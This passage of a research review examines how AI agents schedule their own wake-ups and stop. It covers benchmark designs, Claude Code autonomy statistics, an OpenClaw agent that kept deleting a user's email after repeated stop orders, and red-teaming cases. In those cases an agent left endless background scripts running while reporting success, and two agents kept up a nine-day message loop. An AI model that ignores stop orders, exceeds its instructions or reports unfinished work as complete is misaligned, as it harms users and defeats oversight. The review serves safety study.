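This is some evidence that a model will find something to do if a timer keeps calling it without a task. However, the instructions encouraged activity by describing the agent as "designed for continuous exploration" and requiring it to choose what to explore. A fairer test would use instructions that explicitly allow the model to do nothing.

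Szeider also reports that no agent tried to continue beyond its session or asked for more capabilities. This result is weak evidence about what models would do with a scheduling tool, because these agents had only ten cycles and no such tool.

### The missing comparison

Most of these experiments left at least one of the two decisions to the harness:

| Experiment | What determined when the model ran again | What ended the run |
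|---|---|---|
| PM-Bench | The next step or a channel query | The end of the simulated week |
| SentinelBench | The model's chosen sleep, or an event it described | The model or the time limit |
| *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* | A fixed pause or the watcher | The model or a step limit |
| Park and Choi | The harness, after each cycle | Six cycles |
| Vending-Bench | The harness, immediately | Running out of messages or money |
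| Szeider | The harness, immediately | Ten cycles |

Together, these experiments suggest that models are better at judging when to act or stop when they have a reliable external signal. GPT-5.4 watched more patiently when the harness checked for the event, and the reviewing model in Park and Choi's study made no mistaken approvals once it could see the standard. A signal that only arrives on schedule is less useful, as the reminders imposed in PM-Bench led to many unnecessary actions.

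None of the experiments keeps the model and the waiting task the same and changes only what sets the time of the next call. Maldaner and colleagues come closest to testing a self-paced loop, but they didn't compare it with a fixed timer.

The build-watching task would suit such an experiment. The builds would vary in length, and some would hang. Every wake-up would use the same prompt, and researchers would compare three schedules:

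1. The model chooses each delay.
2. A timer uses equal delays, with the same average number of calls.
3. A timer replays delays that the model chose while watching a different build.

If the delays the model chose beat the equal delays but not the replayed ones, the advantage would come from a general pattern, such as waiting longer each time, which a script could copy. If they beat both, the model would be using what it had learned about the current build.

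The same experiment could test stopping. When the model ended its loop, the harness could let it stop in half the runs and call it once more in the other half. Comparing the two groups would show how often an extra call, like Claude Code's fallback wake-up, saves a build that the model stopped watching too soon.

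## What has been observed in deployed agents

Records from deployed agents can't provide the missing comparison, because users choose different tasks, models and settings. But the records cover far more turns than the experiments, and they include failures that no benchmark was designed to produce.

### How long turns last and who ends them

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how long the model works in interactive Claude Code sessions before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median was about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat.

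Only one turn in a thousand was longer than that, but a heavy user who starts 50 turns a day would have one about every 20 working days. In a later Anthropic study of about 400,000 sessions up to April 2026, average use of Claude Code was 20 hours a week.

The longest turns grew steadily, without jumps when new models came out. Anthropic concludes that better models can't be the only cause, and that existing models could work alone for longer than they do in practice. However, the figures are seven-day averages and users may have switched to new models gradually, both of which would smooth out a jump.

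Turn length is also a poor measure of self-continuation. A turn in which the model waits for an eight-minute build is more than ten times as long as the median but may contain only a few model calls. A self-paced loop that runs all night would consist of many short turns.

New Claude Code users, with around ten sessions, interrupted 5 percent of turns, while more experienced users interrupted about 9 percent. Experienced users also let the agent act without approval more often, in over 40 percent of sessions compared with about 20 percent for newer users. Anthropic attributes this to experienced users watching for problems instead of approving each action. They may also give the model harder tasks, which need more correction.

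Users most often interrupted Claude to provide missing technical context or a correction, which accounted for 32 percent of interruptions. Another 17 percent came when Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much, the category closest to a loop that has run too long. If that 17 percent share is the same for new and experienced users, they interrupt between 0.9 and 1.5 percent of turns for this reason.

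The model often ended its turn to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did so more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. In 35 percent of the cases where it stopped itself, it was offering the user a choice between approaches. The evaluator in Claude Code's `/goal` command can override this kind of pause.

These figures don't show whether the model stopped at the right moments. Anthropic acknowledges that some questions may have been unnecessary, and the count leaves out questions the model should have asked but didn't. Claude classified the reasons for stopping, and privacy limits prevented the researchers from checking the underlying sessions by hand.

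The session data covers only interactive use. For agents that other companies build on its models, Anthropic examined about a million individual tool calls and used Claude to rate groups of similar calls from 1 to 10 for autonomy and risk. System checks during heartbeats scored 8.0 for autonomy, among the highest, but only 1.1 for risk. Anthropic can't reliably link these calls into sessions, so it can't tell how long such an agent ran or whether a timer or the model arranged its next call.

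### The deleted email

An interruption works only if the harness recognizes it. In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, tried to stop an OpenClaw agent from her phone while it was deleting her email.

A user asked an agent to check an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but not to act until she told it to. Willison (2026) reproduces her explanation of what went wrong. The request had worked well on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the harness summarizes the conversation to save space. Compaction lost her original instruction.

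Willison also transcribes a screenshot of the chat:

| Time | Yue's message |
|---|---|
| 6:00 p.m. | A question about what the agent was doing |
| 6:01 p.m. | "Do not do that" |
| 6:02 p.m. | "Stop don't do anything" |
| 6:03 p.m. | "STOP OPENCLAW" |

The agent kept running commands to delete email until Yue ran to the Mac mini that hosted it and killed the processes, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*. Killing the processes stopped the harness, which ended the run.

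The model may never have received her messages during the run, although news reports presented the agent as disregarding her orders. Krebs on Security (2026), for example, describes her pleading with a "preoccupied bot" by instant message.

A chat message to an OpenClaw agent goes first to the Gateway server. In February, the Gateway could handle a message that arrived during a run in two ways:

- If the whole message matched a stop word, the Gateway aborted the run without consulting the model.
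- Otherwise, under the default setting, it held the message until the run ended and then started a new turn with all the waiting messages.

OpenClaw's code change *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases* shows that the stop words at the time were "stop", "esc", "abort", "wait", "exit" and "interrupt". None of Yue's messages matched. Other messages were held in a queue by default, according to the documentation of openskynet, a project based on OpenClaw's code from around that time. If Yue's agent used this default, her orders waited in the queue while the deletions continued. Sending only "stop" would probably have ended the run, as commenters later told her.

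OpenClaw's developers changed the rule within days. The release notes (OpenClaw, 2026) list "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" among the new stop phrases, and the Gateway now ignores punctuation at the end of a phrase. By October, OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* also listed "stop don't do anything", so any of Yue's three orders would now abort a run.

A message must still match a phrase on the list exactly, and "stop deleting my email" isn't on it. By June, though, OpenClaw had changed how it handles other messages by default. They now enter the current run instead of waiting for it to end. The model receives them at its next call and has to act on them.

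That call may come too late if a single shell command is deleting email in a loop, because the model can't read a new message until the command returns. One of the commands in Yue's screenshot had the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old". Killing a background process also takes a separate command, which OpenClaw tells users to ask the agent to run.

The reports all rely on Yue's own posts, so they are effectively one account of the incident. Together with OpenClaw's code, they show how a run can continue after several orders to stop, but not how often this happens. They also don't show that self-scheduling was involved. Yue's request started the work, and nothing in her account suggests that a timer or wake-up kept it going. An ordinary tool-calling loop with the same summary and message queue could have failed in the same way.

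### Exchanges and scripts without an end

Other failures continue after the model has ended its turn. For *Agents of Chaos*, twenty researchers spent two weeks in early 2026 trying to find weaknesses in OpenClaw agents that had email accounts, access to the chat service Discord and permission to run shell commands. In one case study, a researcher made four attempts to draw two agents, Ash and Flux, into endless loops:

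| Request | What the agents did | Duration | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep checking for changed files until nothing changes | Ash checked at increasing intervals | About 3 minutes | Ash declared the files stable |
| Write the time of each check into a file, and monitor whether the file goes out of date | Ash started two background scripts with no stop condition | No end reported | Ash reported success and left the scripts running |
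| Compare notes with the other agent | Flux mistook its own messages for those of a second copy of itself | About 6 minutes | Flux resolved the confusion |
| Answer each of the other agent's messages with thoughts and another question | The agents kept talking, and Flux scheduled a recurring check for new messages | At least 9 days | The owner intervened |

When asked to check until nothing changed, Ash applied that stop condition. The request to monitor a file had no stop condition, and Ash's scripts could run indefinitely without another model call. When the researcher asked what would happen with ten such files, Ash correctly warned that the processes would waste resources and be hard to kill, but it left the existing scripts running and offered to build a larger version.

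In the nine-day exchange, neither agent had to request its own next call, because each message from Ash or Flux was an outside trigger for the other. Every turn could end normally while the conversation continued, so a cap on calls per turn would not have helped. A limit on turns per day, like Springdrift's hourly cap, could have slowed the exchange, and a limit on replies between the agents could have ended it.

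The agents were also following their instructions to reply and ask another question every time. But they went beyond the request by designing a protocol for coordinating with each other. Flux's scheduled check could also have restarted the conversation after a pause.

*Agents of Chaos* reports that the exchange used about 60,000 tokens, which is small for how long it lasted and less than OpenClaw's estimate for a single heartbeat in the main session. If the 60,000 figure covers only the messages, the models processed many more tokens, because each call also reads earlier text.

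Such a loop can be hard to recognize. In an earlier incident, an owner saw two agents replying to each other, panicked and shut down Flux. It later turned out that a user had been stepping in every few messages to prompt them to continue. The message log looked like a self-sustaining loop, but the agents might have stopped without the user.

In another case, Ash had the opposite problem and couldn't end a conversation. After a long argument with a researcher about privacy, it announced more than a dozen times that it was "done responding", but each new message started another turn and Ash replied again. It could end a turn but couldn't mute the channel to prevent the next one.

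#### Schedules the agents didn't use

OpenClaw's heartbeats and cron jobs let the agents continue their projects without waiting for a person. An agent setting up an email account, for instance, could have added the remaining steps to `HEARTBEAT.md` and worked through them at each heartbeat. The agents rarely or never did this without explicit instructions. They usually asked their owners what to do next, even when an owner had told them to act autonomously.

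Faulty software may be part of the reason. Scheduled tasks often failed to run, and people had to restart jobs or trigger heartbeats by hand. On February 10, the researchers installed a newer version of OpenClaw that fixed some of the faults, but they still didn't see agents plan their own work this way.

This suggests that giving a model a scheduling tool doesn't by itself lead it to keep running. The scripts and the recurring check came from requests to monitor something or keep a conversation going. The evidence covers only two models from early 2026, Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, and newer models may behave differently.

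The study can't be used to estimate failure rates either. The researchers were looking for weaknesses and reported selected cases, so four attempts at a loop don't show how often an ordinary request would produce one. But one example is enough to show that an agent can leave a process running with no stop condition and report that the task is complete.

### Who can silence a companion agent

Companion agents, which developers present as friends or partners, often send messages that the user didn't request. Feng and colleagues examined how such agents decide when to speak. They found candidates through social media and eight GitHub searches in October 2026, and judged 93 projects eligible. Two researchers then chose twelve that differed in purpose and design: four companions, four assistants, three components for other agents, and Letta Code, which its developers present as both a companion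 and an assistant. Because the researchers selected for variety, the proportions don't represent personal agents in general.

In most of these systems, code determines when the model can act, using a timer, a period of silence or a window when the user is idle. The model then decides what to do. Letta Code's `Wake` tool also lets the model set the time.

The systems differ more in who can prevent a message:

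| System | What can lead to a message | What can prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| dylan-heartbeat | A set period without a message from the user | The model, by writing `NO_ACTION` |
| GAIA | A reminder or tracked task | The model, if it follows an instruction to stop when a task is obsolete |
| Miru | The model's proposal to speak, for example after a long silence | Code that checks whether the user has recently been active |
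| Sentient | The model's judgment that a suggestion is useful | Code that delays notifications during quiet hours |
| pulse | A heartbeat timer | The user's quiet mode, or the model's choice to rest |

By default, dylan-heartbeat sends a message. If the model wrote "I have nothing to say right now" instead of the exact code for sending nothing, the program would normally send that sentence to the user's phone. In Miru, the program can block a message that the model proposes at a bad moment.

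In the pulse system, a user's quiet controls are separate from the model's choice not to act. The user can turn on quiet mode manually or schedule it, and the heartbeat timer follows that setting. When a heartbeat does call the model, the prompt lets it choose to explore, create something, contact the user or rest.

If the model chooses to rest, the user receives no message, but the timer keeps running, as it does after a `HEARTBEAT_OK` in OpenClaw. The program also saves a short note about the quiet period and includes it in later heartbeats.

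Quiet hours in Sentient do less than quiet mode in pulse. They delay a notification but don't necessarily prevent the model call that produced it.

A user can also try to silence an agent by declining its offers. In the companion N.E.K.O, declining a mini-game delays the next invitation. The assistant Leon reduces similar suggestions when a model classifies the user's reply as a refusal, but the model could misclassify a reply such as "maybe later". GAIA only instructs its model not to repeat a declined offer. Miru records the user's responses to earlier messages in its notes on the relationship, which may influence later contact but don't set a fixed pause.

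Feng and colleagues read the code and prompts but didn't run the systems, so their review shows who can stop a message but not how many unwanted messages they send. That number depends on the models and settings. For example, a model in dylan-heartbeat might write `NO_ACTION` almost every time.

They also interviewed ten people who had built or modified their own companions. One had scheduled a wake-up for her agent, which then looked up a school she had once said she regretted not attending. She knew that "waking him up was programmed", but thought the agent itself decided what to do next. Her account matches the code, in which a timer she had set made the call and the model chose the activity.
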